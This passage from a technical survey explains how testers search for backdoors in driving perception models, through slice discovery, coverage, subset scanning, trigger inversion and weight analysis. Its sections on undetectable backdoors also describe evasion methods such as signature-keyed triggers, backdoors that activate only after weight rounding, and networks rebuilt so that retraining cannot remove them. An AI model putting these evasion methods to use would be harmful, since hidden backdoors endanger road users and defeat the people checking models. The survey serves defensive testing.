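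An embedding of a whole street scene captures little about one missed pedestrian. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore crops the image around each of a detector's errors twice, once tightly and once with its surroundings, and clusters the combined embeddings. In one example, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider crop showed that they were in a motorcycle sidecar. Cropping should help find triggers worn by a person or stuck to a car. However, the clustering step discards isolated errors as noise, so it could miss a trigger that appears only once or twice.

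Once a search has produced many groups, the tester has to decide which to inspect first. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, rank groups partly by how consistent their wrong labels are:

$$\text{coherence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_l p_l \log p_l}{\log L}$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the group's errors that received label $l$ and $L$ is the number of classes. If a backdoor turns every image in a group into "bird", the coherence is 1. If the errors split evenly between two of ten classes, it is 0.70. *CB-SLICE* itself works only on models that predict named concepts before the class, but this score can be computed for any classifier. The full ranking also marks down very small groups, which a tester looking for a rare trigger should avoid.

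People still have to interpret the groups. In a controlled study of 15 people, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* found evidence that two existing methods helped participants form correct hypotheses about a model more than a naive baseline did.

### Labelling attributes and then searching combinations

The second family labels the images first, so every group has a description from the start. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, use this approach partly because clustering can produce meaningless descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Their method has four steps:

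1. Ask a GPT model to suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. Some suggestions come from showing it pairs of images and asking how they differ.
2. List the possible values of each attribute, then have the GPT model assign one value per attribute to every image.
3. Count the images with each single value, then with each combination of two, three or more. Drop any combination with fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it.
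4. Remove combinations on which the model does better than on a simpler combination they belong to, and rank the rest by performance.

The third step saves time because adding a condition never increases the number of images. For combinations of four attributes, the search ran about 510 times as fast as checking every combination separately.

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on cars and pedestrians in KITTI and flagged combinations of three attributes for which the mean IoU was more than 0.2 below the detector's overall mean. They found 4,808 such combinations for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, a stronger detector. These are too many to investigate by hand, and a planted failure might be only one of them.

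Comparing the suspect detector with others would shorten the list. Chen and colleagues tested four detectors and found that their worst tenths of combinations overlapped by 86% on average, so a combination that is among the worst for the suspect but normal for three other detectors would stand out. The overlap was only 31% for three image classifiers, but these were very different kinds of model. Reference models trained the same way as the suspect would probably overlap more.

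### GH-ESD and relations between objects

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a full description for each hypothesis about a failing subset, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Separate labels such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden" would leave out what is hiding the bicycle. A language model proposes some of the hypotheses from general knowledge of what makes the task difficult. Others come from captions that a vision-language model writes for regions of the test images.

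The vision-language model then checks every hypothesis against each region, including those the detector got right. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are its raw scores for answering "yes" and "no", the match score is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as $c$ increases. GH-ESD takes the regions with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by score and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window is above 0.2.

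Taking the steepest slope makes chance results more likely. In a window of five regions with scores spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the best match gives a slope of 20. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which had to be strong and statistically significant. It did about as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78, against 0.77 for the slope. The rank correlation seems safer for a tester worried about false alarms.

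GESD is a benchmark built from about 12,000 images in COCO, KITTI and a set of face photographs. Its errors come from four object detectors and a segmentation model. Three researchers defined 21 failing groups for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the groups.

On detection, an average of 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches for each known group were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2 and 28% for FACTS, a clustering method adapted from image classification. On segmentation, GH-ESD scored 80.5%, with no other method for comparison. It scored zero on one group, surfboards on land that the segmentation model had missed.

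The detection search produced 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 74% of the hypotheses as matching a known group, compared with 36% of the combinations, but it had also helped write the hypotheses. The benchmark is also easier than real test data, because its creators replaced all predictions outside the known groups with correct answers.

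Hypotheses drawn only from the language model's general knowledge scored 62%, while those drawn only from captions scored 21%. This is a bad sign for finding backdoors. General knowledge gives a language model little reason to guess that a detector might miss people in blue T-shirts with a cartoon bear, so the tester would have to rely mainly on the captions.

### How many combinations and how many images

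With $n$ attributes of $v$ values each, there are $\binom{n}{k}v^k$ combinations of $k$ attribute values. The table uses 12 attributes with four values each and assumes that the values are independent and equally common.

| Attributes combined | Combinations | Images per combination in a test set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,056 | 625 |
| 3 | 14,080 | 156 |
| 4 | 126,720 | 39 |

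Some real conditions are much more common than others. If 10% of images are taken at night, 10% in rain, 5% show a cyclist and 20% show someone in orange, about one image in 10,000 will have all four, assuming the conditions are unrelated.

Suppose a backdoor makes the model fail on every image with this combination. After a Bonferroni correction for all 141,904 combinations in the table, a result is significant at the 5% level only if its probability under the normal error rate is below about 3.5 in ten million. If the normal error rate is 10%, this takes seven failures out of seven. If it is 30%, as it might be for cyclists on a wet night, it takes 13 out of 13. A tester who had named the combination in advance would need only two failures at the 10% rate, or three at the 30% rate.

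A tester sampling at random needs about 118,000 images for a 95% chance of collecting seven such images, and about 194,000 for the same chance of collecting 13. Both figures are more than the number of images in BDD100K. HiBug2's default settings would also drop a combination with only seven images, even if the model failed on all of them.

### Combinatorial coverage

Before searching for failures, a tester can check which combinations of conditions appear in the test data. Software engineers call this combinatorial coverage. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) applies it to driving by listing every possible pair of conditions and marking the pairs that appear in at least one image.

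Its example has three kinds of condition, two with three values and one with two, which gives 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs of values. The existing images cover six of these pairs. Adding an image of a curved, muddy road under a cloudy sky covers three more, which raises coverage from 29% to 43%.

With 12 attributes of four values each, there are 1,056 possible pairs of values from different attributes. Each image contains 66 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 images. Covering every four-way combination takes at least 256. But a combination counts as covered after one image, which is too few to measure an error rate. Coverage therefore shows which combinations are untested, but even high coverage does not show that the model works.

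A tester can also compare the combinations in two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures the share of combinations that appear in one dataset but not in the other. The tester could list combinations that appear in recordings from the roads where the vehicle will drive but not in the test set, then collect examples of those first. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a similar way to plan new driving recordings. It notes that historical weather data may not match what a vehicle encountered, so the tester should check labels such as "rain" against the images.

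Testers often test only pairs or triples of conditions because most software faults involve only a few interacting parameters, but attackers don't have to follow that pattern. For example, a test set could cover every pair of ordinary conditions without containing the cone trigger for lane detectors.

### Subset scanning

HiBug2 tests one value of each attribute at a time. If a backdoor responds to yellow or orange clothing on people riding bicycles or scooters, its failures are spread over four combinations, each of which may be too small to stand out. Subset scanning can pool these combinations. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) describes how researchers have used it to find disease outbreaks, among other things.

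*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) adapted the technique to search for groups in which a model's predicted probabilities are wrong. A group can include any non-empty set of values for each attribute, so 12 attributes with four values each give $15^{12}$ possible groups, or about 130 trillion.

To look for a backdoor, the tester can let $y_i$ be 1 if the suspect model gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and use reference models to estimate the normal probability of an error, $\hat p_i$. The score for a group $S$ is then

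$$F(S) = \max_{q}\left[\log(q)\sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S}\log\left(1 - \hat p_i + q\hat p_i\right)\right]$$

where $q$ is the factor by which the odds of an error exceed the normal odds throughout the group. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%. Ten images with six errors score 7.5, while 100 images with 15 errors score only 1.2, so a small group can win if the failure is severe enough.

The search starts from one group and improves it one attribute at a time. For clothing colour, for example, it holds the other attributes fixed and finds the set of colours with the highest score. The score has a mathematical property that lets the search rank the colours and check only a few sets. The search repeats this for every attribute until the score stops rising. The final group may be only locally best, so *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023), which describes the same method,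 recommends several random starting points.

Zhang and Neill test whether the best score could be due to chance by simulating new outcomes from the normal probabilities and running the entire search on each simulated dataset. If one simulation in 100 reaches the observed score, the p-value is about 0.01. This p-value already accounts for the number of groups searched.

One test of the scan used artificial data with four attributes of six values each. In 100 observations, the odds of the outcome were multiplied by about 4.5, enough to raise a 10% probability to 33%. When the affected observations were spread over several related combinations of values, the scan detected the change in roughly 60% of trials, compared with 25% for a regression method that examined combinations individually. The regression method did better when the change affected a single combination of two or three values.

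The scan might therefore suit backdoors that respond to look-alikes, such as the blue rider and the yellow bicycle in *BadDreamer*. Pooling similar riders and bicycles could expose a pattern too weak to detect in any one group, if the attributes include clothing colour.

### Filling rare combinations with synthetic images

When there are too few real images, the tester can make synthetic ones. An image editor can add rain or an orange coat to an existing photograph, and a simulator can produce combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded. *ComOpT* (2021) uses combinatorial coverage to choose scenes for a driving simulator. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, it found scenes in which faults that nobody had planted made the car hit crossing pedestrians or fail to make a simple right turn.

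The search results can guide which images to make. HiBug2 predicts further failures by replacing one value in each failing combination with the most similar alternative, such as a similar colour. In object detection, performance on the predicted combinations was 64.6% worse than overall. Because the predictions extend failures already found, they would not help if the original data contained neither the trigger nor anything like it.

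A synthetic test of a depth model should keep the viewpoint fixed, because a student project at Carnegie Mellon University found that randomly changing the camera's position and angle reduced performance by up to 25%.

Editing can also cause false alarms. A pasted object may have hard edges, the wrong lighting or a different level of blur, and the model may react to these rather than to the object. When Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in a classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they blurred the edges of the patches so that the model would not simply learn to respond to sharp edges. They also warn that even when a generated image appears to show a recognisable object, it may affect a model through a pattern that people don't notice.

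A control image can reveal how much of the added error comes from the pasting itself. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of street photographs, in 25% when the tester pastes an orange umbrella beside them, and in 22% when the tester instead pastes a plain grey shape with the same outline. The umbrella raises the miss rate by 23 points and the grey shape raises it by 20, so most of the umbrella's effect comes from pasting something there.

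Another solution is to edit every image. Every image in Waterbirds, a dataset often used to test slice discovery, shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto another background, so the editing is less likely to explain why a model does worse on water birds shown on land.

### How well these methods fit backdoors

No published study seems to have tested slice discovery on models with planted backdoors. The closest evidence comes from models into which researchers had built other known failures. In the photograph benchmark's wrong-label cases, 1% to 30% of a group's labels were wrong, which resembles a weak subpopulation attack. About six of MCSD's ten highest-ranked images in these cases belonged to the affected group. The attacks by Jagielski and colleagues often used as many wrong labels as right ones, which should make the failure easier to find. But the groups in those attacks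 often had no simple description, whereas the benchmark's groups were named types of object.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) trained models to fail on certain artificial images in a task that involved finding a square. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), existing methods for finding such weaknesses had difficulty when a model had several of them. A backdoored driving model would have many ordinary weaknesses as well as the planted one.

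Some backdoor defences search the training data for a group of poisoned images. One is activation clustering, described earlier. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that it works because the model gives a poisoned image its label for a different reason from a normal image in the same class. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how strongly each training image influences predictions on the others, and search for the group whose members reinforce each other most. They prove that this group is the poisoned one if the trigger is a sufficiently strong feature and their estimates of influence are accurate enough. Both methods have an advantage over slice discovery because poisoned training data always contain the trigger, but a tester who has only the finished model can't use them.

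The result on test data depends on whether the trigger is present and whether the search can describe it. *DeBackdoor* (2025) gives the example of a model that mislabels rams only when they are in a green meadow. HiBug2 should find this if the test set has at least ten such images and the attributes include the background. The jeans backdoor that Wenger and colleagues planted would also be a good test. A researcher could withhold Open Images' object lists and count how often each method identifies jeans as the problem.

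The trigger made of two traffic cones is much harder to find. GH-ESD could express it as "one upright cone beside one lying on its side", but its language model would have to generate that description, and the test set would need several matching images.

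## Backdoors that subset tests miss, and other ways to inspect a model

A search of the test data can find a backdoor only if some of the images trigger it and the tested model is the one that will run in the vehicle, and an attacker can try to prevent both.

### Triggers and models that testing does not reach

Suppose a tester runs a model on 100,000 varied images and finds nothing suspicious. If the trigger appears in three of every 100,000 ordinary images, there is about a 95% chance that the test included it at least once. A rarer trigger could still be missing from the test, and it would still be dangerous if an attacker could create the trigger condition deliberately.

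Tests that change one detail at a time also miss a backdoor that needs several conditions at once. If it needs a cyclist, an orange coat and a wet road, adding any one of these to a photograph may change nothing. With the 12 attributes of four values used earlier, editing 20 photographs for every combination of three values would take about 282,000 images, and every combination of four would take about 2.5 million. A computer could make and score that many, but nobody could check that all the edits had worked. Partial matches may reveal the backdoor, as the blue rider did in *BadDreamer*. But an attacker can train the model to ignore them, as Ma and colleagues did with the black and yellow versions of their T-shirt.

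A backdoor also doesn't have to work every time. If an attacker puts a trigger beside a busy road, every passing car is another chance, so a success rate of 30% may be enough. If the normal error rate on images with the trigger is also 30%, a backdoor that always works raises it to 100%, and by the earlier formula, about four images are enough for a rise of three standard errors. A backdoor that works on 30% of images raises the error rate only to 51%, so the tester needs 43 images. These must all be different, because most vision models always give the same output for the same image.

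Reese and colleagues tested, only in language models, whether detectors built to find reliable backdoors also find weak ones. In a question-answering task, the detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. In a task with larger language models, four detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on reliable backdoors, but on a set of 12 models with weaker ones, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Either result could hold for vision models.

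A model can also change after testing. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs faster on a vehicle's hardware, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can prepare a backdoor that works only after rounding. For example, suppose a trigger affects a neuron through two connections with weights of 0.26 and −0.24. They almost cancel, leaving a net effect of 0.02. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.5 turns them into 0.5 and 0, so the trigger's effect becomes 25 times as large. Tests on the original model could not reveal this backdoor, so the tester should test the exact file that the vehicle will load, and test again after every update.

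### Three levels of undetectability

Better testing can close some of these gaps, but cryptography sets limits that testing cannot overcome. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing an honest training procedure, which produces a model $h$, with a dishonest one, which produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. The key lets the attacker change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if a tester cannot tell which procedure produced the model. The definition has three versions, depending on what the tester can do.

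**Statistic-access undetectability.** The tester sees only averages of some function $q$ of the model's output and the correct label. The backdoor is undetectable to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every $q$ in a given set,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[q(h(X), Y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[q(\tilde h(X), Y)\right]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the distribution of labelled images $(X, Y)$.

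**Black-box undetectability.** The tester can run the model on any inputs they choose but cannot look inside it. For every efficient testing algorithm $A$ that answers 1 for "backdoored",

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which the attacker can increase by using a longer key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for any constant $c$. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

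**White-box undetectability.** The same condition holds even when $A$ receives a complete description of the model, including every weight.

The error rate on a subset is an average of the first kind. Let $q$ be 1 if the model's output differs from the correct label and 0 if it matches. Since $q$ doesn't depend on the image itself, the tester restricts the data to, say, night images:

$$\text{error at night} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{night}}}\left[q(h(X), Y)\right]$$

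For depth estimation, $q$ could be the squared error. The double difference combines four averages of $q$, two for the suspect model and two for the reference. Subset tests on existing images therefore fall under the first definition, which assumes the least powerful tester. Pasting a suspected trigger into images is a black-box test, because the tester chooses the inputs.

A backdoor can be undetectable in the first sense over all images and still be obvious on a subset, because a failure on a rare subset barely changes the overall average. To evade a subset test, the attacker has to keep the change small on every subset the tester tries.

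### A backdoor keyed by a digital signature

A digital signature scheme uses a private key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in any practical amount of time, even after seeing many signed messages.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this to plant a backdoor in any model. They treat the input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ that specifies the answer the attacker wants, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. In an image, the signature could occupy the lowest-order bits of some pixels, where people would not notice it. The backdoored model is

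$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof that no efficient black-box test can detect it is short:

1. The honest and backdoored models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature.
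3. If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of doing that.
4. Any efficient algorithm that only runs the model will therefore almost certainly get the same answers from both.

The argument covers subset tests, pasted triggers and every other efficient method that uses only the model's outputs. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

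A simpler version of the backdoor, which uses a secret checksum instead of a signature, illustrates how unlikely a tester is to trigger it by chance. With a 256-bit checksum, any given image has a $2^{-256}$ chance of triggering the backdoor. A tester who had run a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tried about $2^{88}$ images, with about a $2^{-168}$ chance of success.

Further training may not remove the signature backdoor either. Ordinary images never contain a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the design, training on them gives no reason to adjust the weights that check for one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, changes nothing. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original, and its output is their majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most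 one copy and cannot change the result, so gradient descent leaves every weight as it is. A developer would probably notice a model that could not learn, but an attacker could limit this trick to the part that checks signatures.

The proof does not apply to a tester who can look inside the model and may recognise the signature check. The basic version of the backdoor also needs exact pixel values, which a camera filming a printed sign would not reproduce reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise, but the attack still seems better suited to someone who can alter the digital image than to someone putting objects on a road.

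### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box undetectability. The method, called random Fourier features, passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine waves and trains only the final layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ but never changes the random numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$. The attacker picks a secret key $k$ and chooses each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every wave by half a cycle, and since

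$$\cos\left(2\pi\left(u + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right) = -\cos(2\pi u)$$

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

The attacker uses the client's data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. New encryption standards rely on similar assumptions.

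Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 waves, far smaller than any driving model. The key changed 87% of the model's answers at first, and at least 99.8% with better settings. The first version was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Six statistical tests, three on the random numbers and three on the outputs, found no sign of the backdoor.

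A random fake key also changed about half the answers, as guessing would with only two possible answers, so these models were easy to disrupt even without the secret. Collins and colleagues also ran their tests on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. This suggests that the tests raise few false alarms, but not that they would catch a cruder backdoor. They did not test the hardness assumption, testers who adapt their queries to earlier answers, or the effect of further training. They also warn that the proof may not offer meaningful security at such small sizes.

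In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for deeper networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network has to meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a fixed matrix $A$ of random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into a much smaller number of values, $m$.
- The later layers change the distances between points only within set limits.
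- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values.

The attacker picks a secret pattern $z$, which adds or subtracts 1 at every pixel, and then draws a matrix for which $Az$ is almost zero. Because

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

the later layers receive almost the same values with or without the pattern, and the model gives almost the same output.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the probability of any test flagging a model differs between honest and backdoored models by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a subset test wrongly flags 5% of honest models and $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 1%, it would flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones. This bound holds without any computational hardness assumption. They need one, about lattice problems, only to show that nobody without $z$ can efficiently find pairs of images with such similar outputs.

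A bound of 1% requires the first layer to compress its input by a factor of about 10,000. In the demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 values, so the bound $\sqrt{m/n}$ was about 0.57, which guarantees very little. The backdoor makes the model ignore a speckled pattern, but doesn't let the attacker choose a wrong label. Ignoring speckle on a road image would usually be correct, and the result doesn't show a way to make a model miss a pedestrian.

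Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to practical vision models. They add random noise to the final layers of a trained image classifier, along with a faint pattern in the weights that carries the trigger's signal to the attacker's class. They prove that distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of telling whether random data varies slightly too much along a hidden direction. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time across three types of network.

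However, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy reference that is supposed to give the same labels as the original. If it does, a drop of several points would distinguish the two, so the experiments don't seem to achieve the proof's guarantee. A buyer who has only the backdoored model would still find the drop hard to spot.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) instead uses directions that a modern network has already learned, so the attacker adds no foreign structure. The paper conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable but does not prove it.

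### What the proofs do not show about poisoned data

None of these proofs covers a backdoor planted only by altering training images. The attackers in the proofs add a signature check, choose the model's random numbers or edit its weights, none of which a dishonest labelling company can do. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably doesn't meet the white-box definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick up its traces.

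Their definitions also count a backdoor as undetectable only if triggered inputs are vanishingly rare among the images the model normally sees. Green cars and the groups that subpopulation attacks target are too common to meet this condition.

If an attacker may have controlled the whole training run, the client can try to prevent or neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the client could demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure, though producing one takes far more computation than the training. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure they were generated honestly.

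Another option is to add random noise to several copies of each image and average the model's outputs. This cancels the effect of changes that are much smaller than the noise, such as an altered low-order bit. But it would do little against the cartoon T-shirt, which changes the image far more. Enough noise to hide the shirt would probably hide pedestrians too.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion looks for a change to the input that makes the model behave as an attacker might want. It usually requires the model's weights, a set of clean images and a list of possible target classes. Neural Cleanse, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

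1. Choose a target class $t$.
2. Start with an arbitrary pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.
3. Adjust both to make the model assign the clean images to $t$ while covering as little of each image as possible.
4. Repeat for every class, and flag the model if one class needs a much smaller mask than the others.

The third step minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell\left(f\big((1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \Delta\big),\, t\right) + \lambda \|M\|_1$$

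where $\ell$ is the loss, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\|M\|_1$ is the total size of the mask and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise a large one.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 12, 62, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 84 and 91. The median is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The result is 10.4, and the smallest mask is 61.5 below the median, or 5.9 times that. The usual threshold is 2, so the tester would flag the model and look at the pattern for that class.

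Neural Cleanse tends to miss triggers that cover the whole image, because their masks aren't small. Of two later methods that Choudhary and colleagues describe, FeatureRE searches the network's internal representation, and UNICORN searches both that representation and the image. None of the three methods did much better than guessing against the backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues designed. Averaged over all the tests, the detectors' advantage was 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

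Natural Trojans, which are small patterns that can change a clean model's predictions on most images, cause false alarms. Depth models have no classes to search, but a tester could look for the smallest patch that makes a car's estimated distance jump. Clean depth models may also be vulnerable to such patches, so the tester would need to run the same search on reference models for comparison.

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew larger. One team's method, FEUD, tries to produce triggers that people can recognise. It first computes a pattern that pushes the model towards the target class. An image-captioning step then describes the pattern in words, and an image generator uses the description to turn the pattern into a more realistic picture.

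The team entered FEUD in a 2024 competition based on an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted backdoors. A hundred people saw the recovered pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table covers the 12 triggers that competitors knew about in advance.

| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | Share of people who recognised each one |
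|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Restyled image | 82–100% | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% |
| Natural object | 31–43% | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% |

Most people recognised three of the four natural objects, although these backdoors worked on fewer than half of the images. For the restyled images, people did no better than guessing on average, although those backdoors were far more reliable. Inversion can therefore reveal a trigger even when its success rate is low, and how visually distinctive the trigger is may matter more than how often it works.

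FEUD did not have to decide whether a model had a backdoor. That task is harder, and K-Arm mostly failed at it in the mystery shopping study. But a recognisable picture is useful even if the tester isn't sure the model has a backdoor. If the picture looks like a fork, the tester can collect photographs containing forks and measure the model's error on them.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis doesn't run the model at all. The tester needs the suspect model's weights and a collection of similar models, some known to be clean and others known to be poisoned. One team in TrojAI used this procedure:

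1. For each layer, compute simple statistics of the weights, such as their minimum, maximum, mean and spread.
2. Treat the weights as a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.
3. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the clean models from the poisoned ones using these numbers.
4. Apply the classifier to the suspect model.

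Another version subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's and trains a linear classifier on the differences. It sorts the weights first because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order.

The first procedure worked very well on some tasks. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two of the three rounds on malware detectors, 0.95 and 0.99 in two rounds on models trained by trial and error, and 0.95 on question answering. On object detectors, the only vision models in these results, its AUROC was 0.75, and the classifier's probabilities were barely informative, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%". The object detectors took about 34 hours to analyse, while each of the other rounds took less than an hour.

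Larger models are harder to check this way. When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and the kind of trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small one needs bigger changes to fewer weights. Larger models also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more example models, and a shortage of them may partly explain the drop.

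A tester also has to guess what kinds of poisoned models to include. TrojAI's detectors often overfitted to the models in a particular round, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate and number of training epochs. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, but the gain varied on models held back for a final check.

When few example models were available, one of the more successful approaches was to train several "student" models to copy the suspect model. If the suspect model is poisoned, its weights tend to differ from the students' in ways that a statistical test can detect.

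Weight analysis gives a suspicion score for the model but doesn't identify a trigger or a failing subset. A tester who gets a high score must either find out what the model does wrong or reject it without knowing.

### Searching with outputs alone

Many buyers can run a model but can't see its weights, and they have few images to test it with. *DeBackdoor* (2025) is designed for developers in this position. It starts with templates for common kinds of trigger, such as a patch whose position, size and colour can vary, and searches for the settings that most often produce the same wrong answer.

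The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for this search because it can stay near zero until a candidate trigger is almost right. *DeBackdoor* therefore uses a smoothed version, which can improve before the model's final answer changes. The method detected backdoors almost perfectly across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets.

This search is a more systematic form of pasting in guessed triggers, and it also misses any trigger that the tester's templates can't describe. It would fail against a signature backdoor with any template, because the model's outputs don't change until the signature is exactly right.

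### Other triggers can survive a repair

Once a tester has found a trigger, the developer may try to train the model to ignore it. TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 88%, the fidelity is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.

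That score covers only the trigger used to compute it. Researchers reported in March 2026 that removing a known trigger can leave other triggers working. This may be because the repair teaches the model to ignore one pattern but leaves the internal route from that pattern to the attacker's class, which a different pattern can still use. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor is completely gone.

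After a repair, the tester should run trigger inversion again, paste objects that resemble the original trigger into test images, and repeat the subset tests. For a model in a vehicle, it may be safer to retrain from trusted data than to rely on the repair.

### What each approach needs and can find

In the table, "added pattern" includes patches and whole-image filters. None of the approaches that use only outputs can find a signature backdoor. DistScan, described earlier, looks for unusual class frequencies in an object detector's early predictions.

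| Approach | What the tester needs | Added pattern | Natural trigger | Subpopulation attack, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset test | Outputs, labelled images, reference models | Only through side effects on clean images | Yes, with enough images of it | Yes, with the right grouping |
| Pasting in guessed triggers | Outputs, clean images, a list of guesses | Yes, if a guess is close | Yes, if the object is on the list | No |
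| *DeBackdoor* | Outputs, a few clean images, trigger templates | Yes, if a template fits | Only if a template can imitate it | No |
| DistScan | Early predictions, clean images, class frequencies in the training data | Often, if the backdoor disrupts many objects | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Trigger inversion | Usually weights, clean images and a list of classes | Often for patches, less often for filters | Sometimes | No |
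| Weight analysis | Weights, many clean and poisoned example models | Often in small models, less often in object detectors | Little evidence | Little evidence |
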